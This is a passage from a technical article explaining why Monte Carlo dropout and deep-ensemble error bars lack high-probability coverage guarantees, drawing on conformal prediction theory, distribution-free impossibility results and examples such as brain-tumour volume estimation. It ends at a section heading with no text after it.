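# Why Monte Carlo Dropout and Deep Ensembles Lack High-Probability Error Guarantees

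## Error bars on neural network predictions: the basic notions

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights, that training fits to examples. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles put an error bar on a network's prediction by producing several slightly different predictions for the same input and measuring their spread. Engineers, doctors and scientists often report the result as "the mean plus or minus two standard deviations". No theorem shows that this range contains the true answer 95% of the time for networks trained in practice, though many readers assume it does.

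### One network, one number

*Segmenting with confidence through uncertainty quantification for brain tumor imaging* (Guennoun, Nedelec and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that measure meningiomas, the most common primary brain tumours. Such a network labels each voxel (a small cube of the image) in an MRI scan as tumour or not tumour, and the total volume of the tumour voxels is the estimate of the tumour's volume. Suppose the estimate is 11 cm³ one year and 12 cm³ the next. Whether doctors can conclude that the tumour has grown, and perhaps whether they operate, depends on how far off each estimate may be.

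A single trained network does not supply that information. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs closely match the radiologists' labels, which produces a fixed function that always gives the same volume for the same scan. The network's error on the training scans is a poor guide to its error on new scans, because the weights were fitted to the training scans. Error on scans that the developers kept aside is a much better guide, and most methods that do carry a guarantee start there. But the plain average of that error is one figure for all patients, so it is the same for a round, isolated tumour as for one that has grown along a large vein and looks just like the vein on the scan.

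A network that sorts inputs into classes outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each class, but the calculation of these scores doesn't use a count of how often the network errs on such inputs. The final step, called softmax, takes the exponential of each raw output and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. The scores look like probabilities because they are always positive and add up to one. For example, softmax turns raw outputs of 5 and 0 into 0.993 and 0.007.

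*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) points out that the usual loss for classifiers is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the scores equal the true probabilities. Training therefore pushes the scores in the right direction, but it uses a finite sample, while the expectation covers everything the data source could produce. Far from the sample, little constrains the scores. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) sketches a case in which a fitted curve, extended well past the data and passed through the softmax, gives "class 1" with probability 1. The paper also warns that people often mistake softmax outputs for the model's confidence.

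A classifier is *calibrated* if its scores match its success rate, so that it is right in about 90% of the cases it scores at 0.9. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes networks as tending towards overconfidence, but the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) notes that modern networks are often better calibrated than the older ones studied in much of this literature. A softmax score may therefore well be close to the network's success rate, but checking this requires counting its errors.

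### Noise and ignorance

One of the two broad reasons predictions go wrong is randomness in the outcome itself, called *aleatoric uncertainty*. Two scans can look the same while the tumours behind them differ slightly in size, because a voxel on the border mixes tumour with healthy tissue. More scans of the same kind will not reduce this uncertainty, but a sharper scanner might. *JUCAL* (2026) notes more generally that measuring additional features can reduce uncertainty that otherwise looks irreducible.

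The other reason is *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from not knowing the true relation between input and outcome. If the training set has few post-operative scans, in which scar tissue resembles tumour, many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well but predict different tumour volumes for the next such patient. Training on more post-operative scans would narrow the range of predictions.

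The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not clean. Gillis and Trappenberg treat it as a modelling convention, since the same variation can count as either kind depending on the chosen model and features. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the two terms for more concepts than two terms can distinguish. *Position* (2025), a position paper on language-model agents, describes a case where the data have ruled out all but two models, each certain of a different answer. Epistemic uncertainty is then close to zero if it depends on how many models remain plausible, but at its maximum if it means disagreement between those models, which is what Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles both measure.

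### What an interval can promise

Suppose we want to estimate a coin's bias, meaning its probability of heads, after it lands heads in 8 of 10 tosses. A Bayesian analysis begins with a *prior*, the probabilities of the possible biases before any toss. Here we assume every bias is equally likely. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the tosses into a *posterior*, the probabilities afterwards. The posterior probability that the bias lies between 0.48 and 0.94 is 95%, so that range is a 95% *credible interval*. This probability depends on the prior and the model of the coin.

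A *confidence interval* comes from a procedure with a guaranteed long-run success rate. For the same tosses, a standard exact method due to Clopper and Pearson gives 0.44 to 0.97. If we repeated the ten tosses and the calculation many times, at least 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the coin's fixed true bias, whatever that bias is. The confidence interval is similar to the credible interval here, but it does not depend on a prior.

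For a neural network, the prior and posterior are probability distributions over the weights. The posterior describes which weight settings remain plausible given the training data, and a Bayesian prediction averages over all of them. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, this calculation is intractable for all but the simplest networks, so people approximate it.

The *coverage* of an interval method is the fraction of test cases in which its interval contains the true answer. Anyone with labelled test cases can measure it, however the method constructs its intervals. A method is calibrated if its 80% intervals contain the true answer in about 80% of cases, its 90% intervals in about 90%, and likewise at other levels.

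A count on old cases is informative about new ones only if the two are alike in the right way. The usual condition is *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the data points does not change their joint probability. Scans taken at one hospital, on one machine, over a short period come close to meeting this condition because their order carries no information. A series that spans a scanner replacement does not meet it. *Distribution shift* means that the inputs in use come from a different source than the training data. Guennoun and colleagues trained their networks on scans from San Francisco and also tested them on patients from Duke University in North Carolina, which is an ordinary kind of shift.

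### Two ways to get several answers

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting. It sets a random selection of the network's units to zero at each training step, and developers normally switch it off once training ends. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. The same input goes through the network many times, each time with different units set to zero, and the average output is the prediction. Gal and Ghahramani, who introduced the method, argued that training with dropout amounts to approximate Bayesian inference.

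A deep ensemble is a set of networks, typically five, trained on the same data but with different random starting weights and a different random ordering of the data. The prediction is again an average. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented the approach as a non-Bayesian alternative, and in their full method each network also estimates the noise in the outcome.

For either method, the *spread* is the standard deviation of the predictions for one input. If five networks predict a tumour's volume as 11.2, 11.9, 12.0, 12.3 and 12.6 cm³, the mean is 12.0 cm³ and the spread is about 0.5 cm³, so "mean ± 2 spreads" runs from about 11 to 13 cm³.

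Convenience explains much of the methods' success. The Bayesian networks of the time needed changes to training and, in some versions, twice as many parameters. Monte Carlo dropout leaves the trained model unchanged, though it needs extra passes at prediction time. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) attributes its place as a standard baseline to its simplicity and small training overhead. A deep ensemble takes five training runs instead of one, but the runs are independent and need little tuning. The dropout paper is also heavily cited, and Paper Digest's *Most Influential ICML 2016 Paper* (2026) ranks it first among papers from that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard for uncertainty in deep learning, but caution that their lead narrows once the individual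 networks are properly calibrated.

### Ranking cases and bounding errors

The methods also became popular because they often work, at least for choosing which inputs to hand to a person. Gal and Ghahramani suggested this use, for example when a machine sorts letters by postal code. It requires only that the spread be larger where errors are more likely. In *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation*, the error rate was roughly twice as high in the most uncertain third of cases as in the least uncertain third. When the model answered only the least uncertain 70% of cases, its accuracy on them rose above 95%.

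*Ranking* means putting cases in order of risk, and *bounding* means stating how large the error may be in a given case. An error bar is supposed to bound the error. Multiplying or dividing every spread by ten would make reasonable error bars far too wide or too narrow, but the order of the cases would stay the same. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) draws the same distinction for confidence scores, between a discriminative score, which tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and a calibrated score, which roughly matches how often the answers are right. Common measures of ranking, such as the rank correlation between spread and error, do not depend on the scale of the spreads, so a high value is no evidence about coverage.

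In the tumour study, the width of the Monte Carlo dropout intervals had a correlation of 0.74 with the error in volume on 68 test scans. Some of this correlation may arise because large tumours have both wide intervals and large errors, but an association remained after Guennoun and colleagues divided by tumour volume, though with more scatter for dropout than for their own method. The widths were therefore useful for ranking the scans by error, but the nominal 95% intervals contained the true volume in only 66% or 72% of the scans, depending on the dropout rate. At Duke, coverage fell to between 17.6% and 20.7%, and a difference in image preprocessing there may account for part of the drop.

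An ensemble's spread can also rank errors well while misstating their size, sometimes by a wider margin. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested a model that predicts the motion of a four-legged robot and uses the spread of five predictors as a warning signal. A hundred steps ahead, the rank correlation between spread and error was 0.90. If errors were normally distributed with the spread as their standard deviation, 68% of them would fall within one spread of the prediction, but in the released model only 4.6% did. The model's design contributes to the shortfall, since the predictors share most of their network and each receives the group's average as its next input. Letting each run on its own predictions raised the figure to 33%. These results come from one robot and one dataset, so the exact numbers matter less than the fact that the high rank correlation did not reveal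 the problem.

Error bars can also be too wide. In *Eigen-guided transformer*, a study of forecasts for kidney patients, the "50%" intervals from Monte Carlo dropout contained 80.1% of the true values and the "95%" intervals contained 98.0%. Dropout intervals tend to be too narrow, but widening these to correct for that would have made their coverage worse. Lower prediction error does not ensure reliable error bars either. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) compared the two methods on simulated impacts of a car's bumper beam. Nine of the ten networks in the ensemble had roughly half the prediction error of the dropout network, but the ensemble's bands were still severely overconfident on the five simulations held back for testing.

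The spread of an ensemble's predictions does not always rank them well by error, so the ranking has to be tested. In *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026), four networks predicted the energies of molecules, and the rank correlation between their spread and the actual error was only 0.229. Using the spread to sort predictions into reliable and unreliable was right 57.6% of the time, whereas calling every prediction reliable would have been right 60% of the time. The paper's explanation is that networks trained on the same data make the same mistakes about kinds of molecule that the data underrepresent.

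### Where the 95% would have to come from

An interval of two standard deviations either side of a prediction contains the true value 95% of the time if the errors are normally distributed around zero and the standard deviation is that of the errors. The spread is the standard deviation of the predictions, so it measures how far they are from one another rather than how far they are from the truth. Suppose all five networks in the tumour example miss the part of the tumour that runs along a vein, and the true volume is 15 cm³. The spread is still 0.5 cm³ and the interval still runs from 11 to 13 cm³, but the error is 3 cm³, six times the spread.

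Noise in the outcome is a second source of error that the spread between networks does not measure. Five networks that have all learned that a coin is fair agree about its chance of heads, but they still can't predict the next toss. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured this effect on the task of predicting songs' release years. When they trained five networks without a noise estimate and built intervals from the spread alone, the "80%" intervals contained only 20% of the true years. When they added the noise estimate from their full method, a count on test data showed that the intervals were well calibrated on that dataset.

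Both methods return a number for any input, even one unlike anything in the training data. Reading "mean ± 2 spreads" as "right 95% of the time" requires a link between how much the predictions disagree and how far they are from the truth. Neither the dropout passes nor the extra networks provide that link by themselves.

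## What a high-probability error guarantee says and what it must assume

A theorem could connect an error bar to the truth. It would have to state a probability, which means little until we know what varies and what stays fixed. "95% coverage" might mean that the intervals contain the truth for 95% of patients, that 95% of the hospitals that train a model get a good one, or that with 95% probability no scan anywhere has an error larger than its error bar. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) points out that each choice of what to treat as random gives a different notion of coverage.

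Let X be a new input, such as a scan, and let Y be its outcome. C(x) is the interval that a method returns at input x after training on n examples, and P[...] is the probability of the event in brackets. A guarantee is *distribution-free* if it holds for every possible source of data, usually assuming the examples are drawn independently from that source.

### Covering the outcome or covering the function

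Suppose a doctor wants to tell a patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Among all patients with the same age, history and symptoms (the input x), the average drop may be 12 mmHg, while individual drops range from 5 to 20. The average is the *true function* f(x), and the patient's own drop is the outcome Y. An interval from 11 to 13 contains f(x) but misses most of these patients' drops.

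Haußmann and colleagues call uncertainty about f *inference uncertainty* and uncertainty about Y *predictive uncertainty*. The patient cares about Y, but an engineer who runs a machine thousands of times at the same settings may care only about f, because the noise averages out. If the outcomes contain no noise, as in a deterministic crash simulation, Y equals f(x) and the distinction disappears.

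Coverage is much easier to check for Y than for f, because we can't observe f(x) directly unless the same input recurs many times. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, call the two problems fundamentally different for this reason. Much stronger impossibility results apply to coverage of f.

### Four guarantees

*Marginal coverage* averages over everything:

P[Y ∈ C(X)] ≥ 1 − α

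The training data, the new input and its outcome all vary, while the data source and the training procedure stay fixed. *Discriminative Jackknife* (Alaa and van der Schaar, 2020) makes coverage under these conditions a basic requirement for error bars on deep networks. It argues that the approximate inference in Monte Carlo dropout puts coverage at risk, and describes deep ensembles as ad hoc and without a formal guarantee.

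Marginal coverage is useful to a laboratory that reads thousands of scans and cares about its average error rate, but much less useful to a single patient. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber et al., 2019) describes blood-pressure intervals that are never right for patients under 25 but still right for 95% of patients overall, because coverage above 95% among older patients makes up the difference. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) reports a milder imbalance in a spam filter that returned sets of possible labels meant to miss the right label 5% of the time. Over eight random splits of the data, the average miss rate was 5.75% overall, but 9.06% for spam and 3.64% for ordinary email.

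*Training-conditional coverage* concerns the one model that a user actually has. Suppose 100 hospitals each collect their own data and train their own model. Marginal coverage of 95% is compatible with 95 hospitals whose intervals always contain the truth and five whose intervals never do. A hospital that trains once and uses the result for years would want to exclude that possibility, which takes a statement with two probabilities:

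P[the trained model's coverage ≥ 1 − α] ≥ 1 − δ

The model's coverage is an average over new inputs and outcomes, and the outer probability refers to the draw of the data. Statisticians call this a "probably approximately correct", or PAC, guarantee. Vovk proved one for split conformal prediction, which sets the width of its intervals from the errors on held-out examples. With m held-out examples, the probability that the true miss rate exceeds its target by more than √(ln(1/δ)/2m) is at most δ. For m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this margin is 3.9 percentage points, so a method that targets a 5% miss rate has a true miss rate of at most 8.9% with 95% probability. In the spam experiment, which used 999 held-out examples, the measured miss rates on the eight splits ranged from 4.1% to 7.7%.

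Marginal coverage doesn't imply training-conditional coverage. Full conformal prediction, which is related to the split method but uses all the data for both training and calibration, has proven marginal coverage. But *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (Bian and Barber, 2022) shows that for any source with continuous inputs, one can construct a training algorithm that, in very large samples, has a probability close to α of producing a model with almost no coverage. The algorithm is artificial, but a proof that makes no assumptions about the training algorithm must account for it.

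*Conditional coverage* fixes the input:

P[Y ∈ C(x) given X = x] ≥ 1 − α, for every x

Only the training data and the outcome vary. The formal definition exempts sets of inputs with probability zero. The patient under 25 needs this guarantee, and most people probably assume it when they see "95%" beside an individual prediction.

A *uniform error bound* concerns the function f:

P[for all x: |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ η(x)] ≥ 1 − δ

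Here μ(x) is the prediction and η(x) is the width of the error bar on either side. The function f is unknown but fixed, the noise in the training outcomes varies, and the new input is not random. If the bound holds for a given dataset, it holds at every input, including inputs that someone selects after looking at the predictions, so it is the right guarantee for a program that searches for the best design or controls a robot. Such a search tends to end at inputs where the model is too optimistic, so a guarantee about the average input is of little use there. An interval for a new outcome must also allow for the noise in that outcome, which η does not include.

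Because "for all x" is inside the brackets, the bounds must hold at every input simultaneously with the stated probability. With "for all x" outside, each input has its own 95% chance of a correct bound, and the bound may fail somewhere in nearly every dataset. If failures at 100 inputs were independent, all 100 bounds would hold together only 0.6% of the time. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk et al., 2026) extends bounds for single inputs to all inputs in two steps. It first lays a grid over the input space and divides the permitted failure probability among the grid points, so with 100 points and δ = 0.05 each gets 0.0005. It then uses a continuity assumption to limit how much the error can change between neighbouring points.

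### The parts of such a theorem

Teutsch and colleagues' result is a convenient example because it states each part of the guarantee explicitly. It begins with a probability space, which specifies what varies (here, the measurement noise) and how. It then assumes that the function's complexity, by a certain measure, is at most B, a number the user must know. It also assumes that the noise belongs to a known class, such as noise with a known maximum size.

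The assumption has to specify the degree of smoothness. Lee and Barber point out that a known degree of smoothness allows confidence intervals that shrink at a known rate as data accumulate. No method can achieve the same rate by estimating an unknown degree of smoothness from the data.

The theorem must also give a width that the user can compute. A doctor can't use a proof that some finite η exists if η depends on the unknown f. Teutsch and colleagues compute theirs from the training inputs, B, the noise level and δ. The proof must hold for finite samples too. Many results in statistics describe what happens as n goes to infinity, and a hospital with 300 scans usually can't tell how close it is to that limit.

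The spread of an ensemble or of a set of dropout passes could serve as the width in such a guarantee. But the guarantee also needs an assumption about f and a probability that the error stays within the width, and the definition of the spread includes neither.

### Two functions, one dataset

A short argument shows that no training method, however good, can provide a guarantee at a specific new input without the assumption.

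In the tumour-scan example, suppose the labels have no noise and x\* is a scan outside the training set. Let f be the true function, with f(x\*) = 12 cm³, and let g be a function that equals f at every training scan but has g(x\*) = 22 cm³. If g were the true function instead, the radiologists would have given every training scan the same label. The dataset is therefore the same in both cases, and so is the interval that a training method returns at x\*. An interval shorter than 10 cm³ cannot contain both 12 and 22, so it misses the true value in at least one case, and the data do not indicate which.

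Randomness in training, such as random starting weights, makes the interval vary from run to run, but the distribution of intervals is the same whether f or g is true. Suppose the interval contains 12 with probability at least 95% when f is true, and 22 with probability at least 95% when g is true. Then in at least 90% of runs it contains both numbers, so it is at least 10 cm³ long. If we had chosen g(x\*) = 1,000 cm³, it would have to be at least 988 cm³ long in those runs. Training more networks doesn't change this, because they all learn from the same data. Label noise doesn't change it either if the noise is the same in both cases, because the datasets still have the same distribution.

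There are two ways to get a guarantee. The first is to exclude g by assumption. If we know that the volume cannot change faster than a certain rate as the scan changes, g is impossible whenever x\* is close enough to a training scan. The largest gap still possible determines how wide the interval must be. Kernel and Lipschitz bounds use this approach.

The other option is to average over random new scans instead of guaranteeing anything about x\* in particular. A function that differs from f at a single scan hardly matters, because that scan will almost never come up. If a function differs from f on a large share of all scans, the difference will very probably show up in some held-out scans. Conformal prediction relies on this. Its guarantee covers only the average scan, so one might ask whether a cleverer method could give each input its own guarantee without assumptions.

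### Why conditional coverage needs infinitely long intervals

No method can usefully guarantee coverage at each input without assumptions about the data distribution. Lei and Wasserman (2012) proved this in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, and Vovk adapted their proof. In the version given by Barber and colleagues, any method with distribution-free conditional coverage has intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input, apart from inputs that have a positive probability of recurring exactly.

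The proof applies the two-functions idea to whole data sources. Suppose the method trains on 1,000 examples from any source P with continuous inputs. Around an input x₀, choose a region so small that a random input falls in it with probability one in a million. Let Q be a source that is identical to P outside the region but spreads the outcomes evenly between −B and B inside it. The chance that any of the 1,000 training inputs lands in the region is below 0.1%, so P and Q nearly always produce datasets that look alike, and the method returns nearly the same intervals for both. Under Q, an interval for an input in the region must contain the outcome 95% of the time, which requires an average length of at least 1.9B. The average length under P must then be almost as great. Since B can be arbitrarily large, no finite length is enough.

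Even if the source P is smooth and simple, its intervals have infinite average length, because the guarantee must also hold for Q and the data cannot rule out Q.

Classification has a similar limit. Vovk shows that each possible label must be in the prediction set with probability at least 1 − α. With ten labels and α = 0.05, the sets therefore contain at least 9.5 labels on average. A useless method can meet the requirement by returning every label with probability 95% and no labels otherwise. Inputs that recur exactly, such as answers to a short questionnaire, are an exception. For these, a method can use only the past cases with identical answers, and the intervals can be narrow if there are enough such cases.

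Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement: 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, even if coverage fails for some smaller groups. A crude way to achieve this is to demand 99.5% marginal coverage. Misses then affect at most 0.5% of all patients, so even if they all fell within one tenth of the patients, the miss rate there would be at most 5%. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can meet the requirement with intervals that are meaningfully shorter on average, because a "group" may be any set of inputs, however irregular. Finite data cannot rule out that the inputs fully determine the outcomes. If they do, one possible group is exactly the patients whose intervals are wrong, plus enough others to reach 10%.

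### Why intervals for the true function cannot shrink

Without assumptions, f(x) is no easier a target than Y, even though f(x) is an average and averages become more precise with more data. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) shows this for outcomes that are 0 or 1, such as whether a patient has a complication after surgery. Here f(x) is the probability of a complication for patients with the record x. The requirement is only marginal, so the interval must contain f(X) for 95% of new patients on average. If a method achieves this for every source, its intervals must also contain the outcome Y itself at least 95% of the time whenever inputs are continuous.

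Two imaginary hospitals show why. In hospital A, every patient has a 50% risk of a complication. In hospital B, half of the possible patient records always lead to a complication and the other half never do, with no pattern to tell them apart. No record appears twice, so the data from both hospitals look like fair coin tosses. In hospital B, each patient's true probability is 0 or 1 and equals the outcome, so a valid interval must contain the outcome. The method cannot distinguish the hospitals, so its intervals must also contain the outcome in hospital A, even though the true probability there is 0.5 for everyone.

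Barber turns this into a minimum average interval length. With 95% coverage and a true risk of 50% for every patient, the intervals must average at least 0.95 in length, nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. With a true risk of 10%, the minimum is 0.75. The sample size does not appear in the formula, so even a billion patients would not lower the minimum. Barber also constructs a method that comes close to the minimum when the data allow a good estimate of f, so the bound is not just the result of a loose proof.

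When inputs never repeat, a distribution-free theorem cannot justify routinely reporting a complication risk as "10%, plus or minus 2 points". A model's intervals may well be right even when they are this narrow, but justifying them requires an assumption about how the risk varies between similar patients.

The problem is worse when outcomes have no known upper limit. Suppose one outcome in a million is replaced by a billion. A sample of 1,000 will contain no such case 99.9% of the time, but the population mean rises by about 1,000. A larger replacement value can raise the mean by any amount. Lee and Barber prove that when outcomes have no such limit, a distribution-free interval for the mean must contain any given number with probability at least 1 − α. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for the median, so replacing the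 mean with a measure less sensitive to extreme values does not avoid the problem.

Lee and Barber found that, when outcomes have known limits and the inputs take M about equally likely values, intervals for f can shrink towards zero if M is much smaller than n², but not if it is much larger. The threshold is n² because a method needs repeated inputs to separate noise from real differences in f, and repeats begin to appear once n is around the square root of M. The birthday problem shows the same effect, since 23 people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday among 365 days. With 1,000 examples, the threshold is about a million distinct inputs, which a form with 20 yes-or-no questions already reaches if all combinations of answers are about equally common. Knowing the distribution of the inputs does not help, since the missing information is how Y depends on X.

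### Promises that survive

A method can guarantee coverage within groups that are fixed in advance and contain enough data. When Vovk calibrated the spam filter separately for spam and for ordinary email, the average miss rates were 5.15% and 5.10%, instead of 9.06% and 3.64%. Lei and Wasserman divide the input space into cells and guarantee coverage in each, which they call *local validity*. The impossibility proof does not apply here because every cell has a positive probability, so it can supply repeated observations. Under smoothness conditions, the cells can shrink as the data grow, and coverage then approaches conditional coverage.

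The groups may overlap, and there may be infinitely many of them, if they are simple enough. Barber and colleagues measure simplicity by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the groups can split in every possible way. They consider groups of the form "all patients within a certain distance of this one", which seem natural for medicine. The VC dimension of these groups is one more than the number of input variables. With a handful of variables and a large dataset, useful intervals are possible. But for scans with a million voxels, each a separate variable, the method needs at least about half a million scans. With fewer, by their lower bound, it can do no better than the crude solution of much stricter marginal coverage. The bound assumes a slightly stronger guarantee, which holds for all exchangeable data and not only for independent draws.

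One remaining option for the true function f is to construct an interval for a smoothed version of it. Barber mentions this as a possible direction, following earlier work on confidence bands. Such an interval does not cover sharp local features of f, such as a small set of unusual scans on which the model fails.

*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) shows that marginal coverage also limits the share of inputs with low coverage. Suppose the overall miss rate is at most 5%. If more than 10% of inputs had a miss rate above 50%, they alone would push the overall rate above 5%. So at least 90% of inputs have coverage of at least 50%. In general, if the overall miss rate is at most α, coverage is at least 1 − α/s on all but a share s of the inputs, with no assumptions about the source.

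The 50% bound is far below 95%, but it improves if coverage varies little between inputs. Colombo derives a sharper bound from the variance of coverage across inputs and estimates that variance for several conformal methods on four standard datasets. The estimates range from 0.007 to 0.015. If they are accurate, the lower bound on coverage for 90% of inputs rises from 50% to between 58% and 70%. The true variances may be smaller, because each estimate of local coverage averages over only a few neighbouring examples and so includes considerable sampling noise. Proving a higher bound this way still requires a limit on the estimation error, and that limit is itself an assumption about how coverage varies between inputs.

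The assumption-free version weakens as the share of excluded inputs shrinks, until it guarantees nothing, so it does not contradict the impossibility theorems. With 95% marginal coverage, it guarantees no coverage above zero across 99% of inputs. Guaranteeing 95% coverage on 99% of inputs this way would require 99.95% marginal coverage.

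## Monte Carlo dropout: what its spread measures

The best-known justification for Monte Carlo dropout explains why the method resembles Bayesian inference, but it does not bound the error. In simple cases, the spread can be calculated exactly, and it depends much more on the dropout rate and network size than on the amount of data.

### The algorithm

The *dropout rate* p_d is the probability of setting a given unit to zero. Each training step draws a new random *mask* that determines which units to drop, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error of the remaining network. Developers usually add *weight decay*, a penalty equal to a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights.

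To make a prediction for one input, Gal and Ghahramani use the following steps:

1. Draw a new mask for every layer that has dropout.
2. Run the input through the masked network and record the output.
3. Repeat this T times with independent masks.
4. Average the T outputs to get the prediction.
5. Compute the variance of the T outputs and add 1/τ, the assumed variance of the noise in the outcome.

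The spread does not include the 1/τ term. As the number of passes T grows, the spread converges to a value determined by the weights, the dropout rate and the input. More passes therefore make the estimate of the spread more precise, but they don't bring the spread any closer to the actual error.

Gal and Ghahramani calculate τ as (1 − p_d)l² / (2Nλ), where N is the number of training examples and l is a setting of the prior that describes how quickly the function is likely to vary. The formula does not use the network's errors. The *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026) describes a version in which each pass also outputs a noise estimate, which can differ between inputs.

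### Dropout as variational inference

*Variational inference* replaces a posterior that is too hard to compute with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For dropout, each member of the family is the distribution produced by applying random masks that zero some of the weights in a fixed set, and training chooses that set.

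Up to a constant, the KL divergence from such a distribution q to the posterior equals

−E_q[log p(data | weights)] + KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term is the average misfit to the data over random masks. Gal and Ghahramani estimate it with one mask per example, as ordinary dropout training does. They approximate the second term by a sum of squared weights, which is weight decay. With suitable values of τ and l, ordinary dropout training therefore minimises an approximation to the variational objective, so the method works on existing networks without retraining.

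The derivation does not limit how far the best member of the family is from the posterior. Even the exact posterior would only give credible intervals, whose probabilities depend on the prior and the model. Gal and Ghahramani also warn that the mean and variance give only a glimpse of the predictive distribution, because it is likely to have many peaks. The interval within two standard deviations of the mean therefore need not contain 95% of the dropout predictions. For an arbitrary distribution, it is only guaranteed to contain at least 75%.

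Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, found a more basic problem with this argument, which is that its KL divergence is undefined. The divergence is defined only if every region with zero probability under the posterior also has zero probability under q. With dropout, each row of weights is either zero or one fixed vector, so q puts all its probability on a finite set of points. A Gaussian prior gives any finite set probability zero, and so does the resulting posterior.

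Gal and Ghahramani dealt with this by replacing each point with a very narrow Gaussian, and Gal's doctoral thesis restricted both distributions to a fine grid. Hron and colleagues prove that both approaches lead to the same objective in the limit, after subtracting a term that grows to infinity but does not depend on the weights. This makes the training objective rigorous. However, the new objective no longer bounds the probability of the data under the model, and variational inference often uses that bound to choose the prior's settings. Hron and colleagues leave open whether minimising the new objective gives a sensible approximation to the posterior.

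### A finite set of functions

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, tested the approximation on a problem with a known posterior. The true function is a weighted sum of ten fixed bumps, the noise level is known, and only the weights are unknown. Dropout either keeps each fitted weight or sets it to zero, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible functions. None of them is the true function, so the dropout posterior assigns it zero probability. The KL divergence from the exact posterior to the dropout posterior is infinite, compared with 0.8 to 4.2 for the Gaussian approximations in the same test.

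A Gaussian also gives the true weights probability zero, as it does any single point. But it gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the true weights, while the dropout posterior gives none to a small enough neighbourhood. This is strong evidence against treating dropout as a close approximation to the posterior. It does not settle how often the intervals contain the true output, because an interval can still do so if some of the 1,024 functions lie above that output and others below.

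The positions of the 1,024 functions matter more for the error bar. Training chooses ten weights, and the other combinations come from setting some of them to zero. If the data determine one weight precisely and another hardly at all, dropout still removes both equally often, whereas a posterior would vary the poorly determined weight more. Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest viewing dropout as a different Bayesian model in which the masks are extra unknowns. In that view, the method draws the masks from their prior and never updates their probabilities with data.

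### A case with an exact formula

Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, calculate the spread for a model that estimates a single number, such as the mean of a set of measurements. Its output is the sum of K weights, and dropout removes each weight with probability p_d. They assume that training brings all the weights to the same value w. The number of weights that remain in a pass has a binomial distribution, so the output has

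mean = wK(1 − p_d) and variance = w²K·p_d(1 − p_d)

Training on squared error minimises the expected squared distance between the output and the sample mean ȳ. This equals the variance plus the squared difference between the output's mean and ȳ. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = ȳ / (K − K·p_d + p_d)

Substituting this into the variance gives

Var = K·p_d(1 − p_d)·ȳ² / (K − K·p_d + p_d)²

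Neither the number of measurements n nor their noise σ appears in the formula. With K = 500, ȳ = 10 and p_d = 0.2, the variance is 0.050 and the spread is about 0.22. The average output is 9.995, so the model estimates the mean well.

The standard error, σ/√n, measures the uncertainty of a sample mean. The table compares it with the spread for three datasets whose sample mean is about 10. The last column assumes normally distributed noise.

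| Measurements n | Noise σ | Standard error | Dropout spread | How often ± 2 spreads contains the true mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.22 | practically always |
| 3,200 | 10 | 0.18 | 0.22 | about 99% |
| 32 | 10 | 1.8 | 0.22 | about 20% |

The dropout interval is far too wide for the large, precise dataset and far too narrow for the small, noisy one. It is about right with 3,200 noisy measurements, but only by coincidence.

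Verdoja and Kyrki also trained this model on 3,200 values with σ = 1 and again with σ = 10. The measured spreads were 0.24 and 0.28, so ten times as much noise raised the spread by about 15%. They attribute the differences from the theoretical value to sampling noise. Slightly unequal weights may also contribute, since they increase the variance for the same average output. Raising the dropout rate from 0.2 to 0.5 has a much larger effect, doubling the theoretical spread to 0.45.

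The spread is also proportional to ȳ, so it depends on the zero point of the measurement scale. For an average temperature of 10 °C, the spread is 0.22 degrees, but for the same data in kelvin, where the average is 283, it is 6.3 degrees.

A larger network with nonlinear units behaved similarly. On noise-free curves, the spread rose and fell with the height of the curve. On 32,000 noisy values around a constant, the spread depended on whether the last layer had a bias, an added term that dropout does not affect. With a bias, training set it to that constant and the weights to zero, so the spread vanished. Without one, the spread was the same everywhere and depended on the dropout rate. Verdoja and Kyrki suggest using dropout only in the inner layers when outputs vary widely, because nonlinear layers after the last dropout layer can make the spread depend less on the size of the output.

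### More data with the same spread

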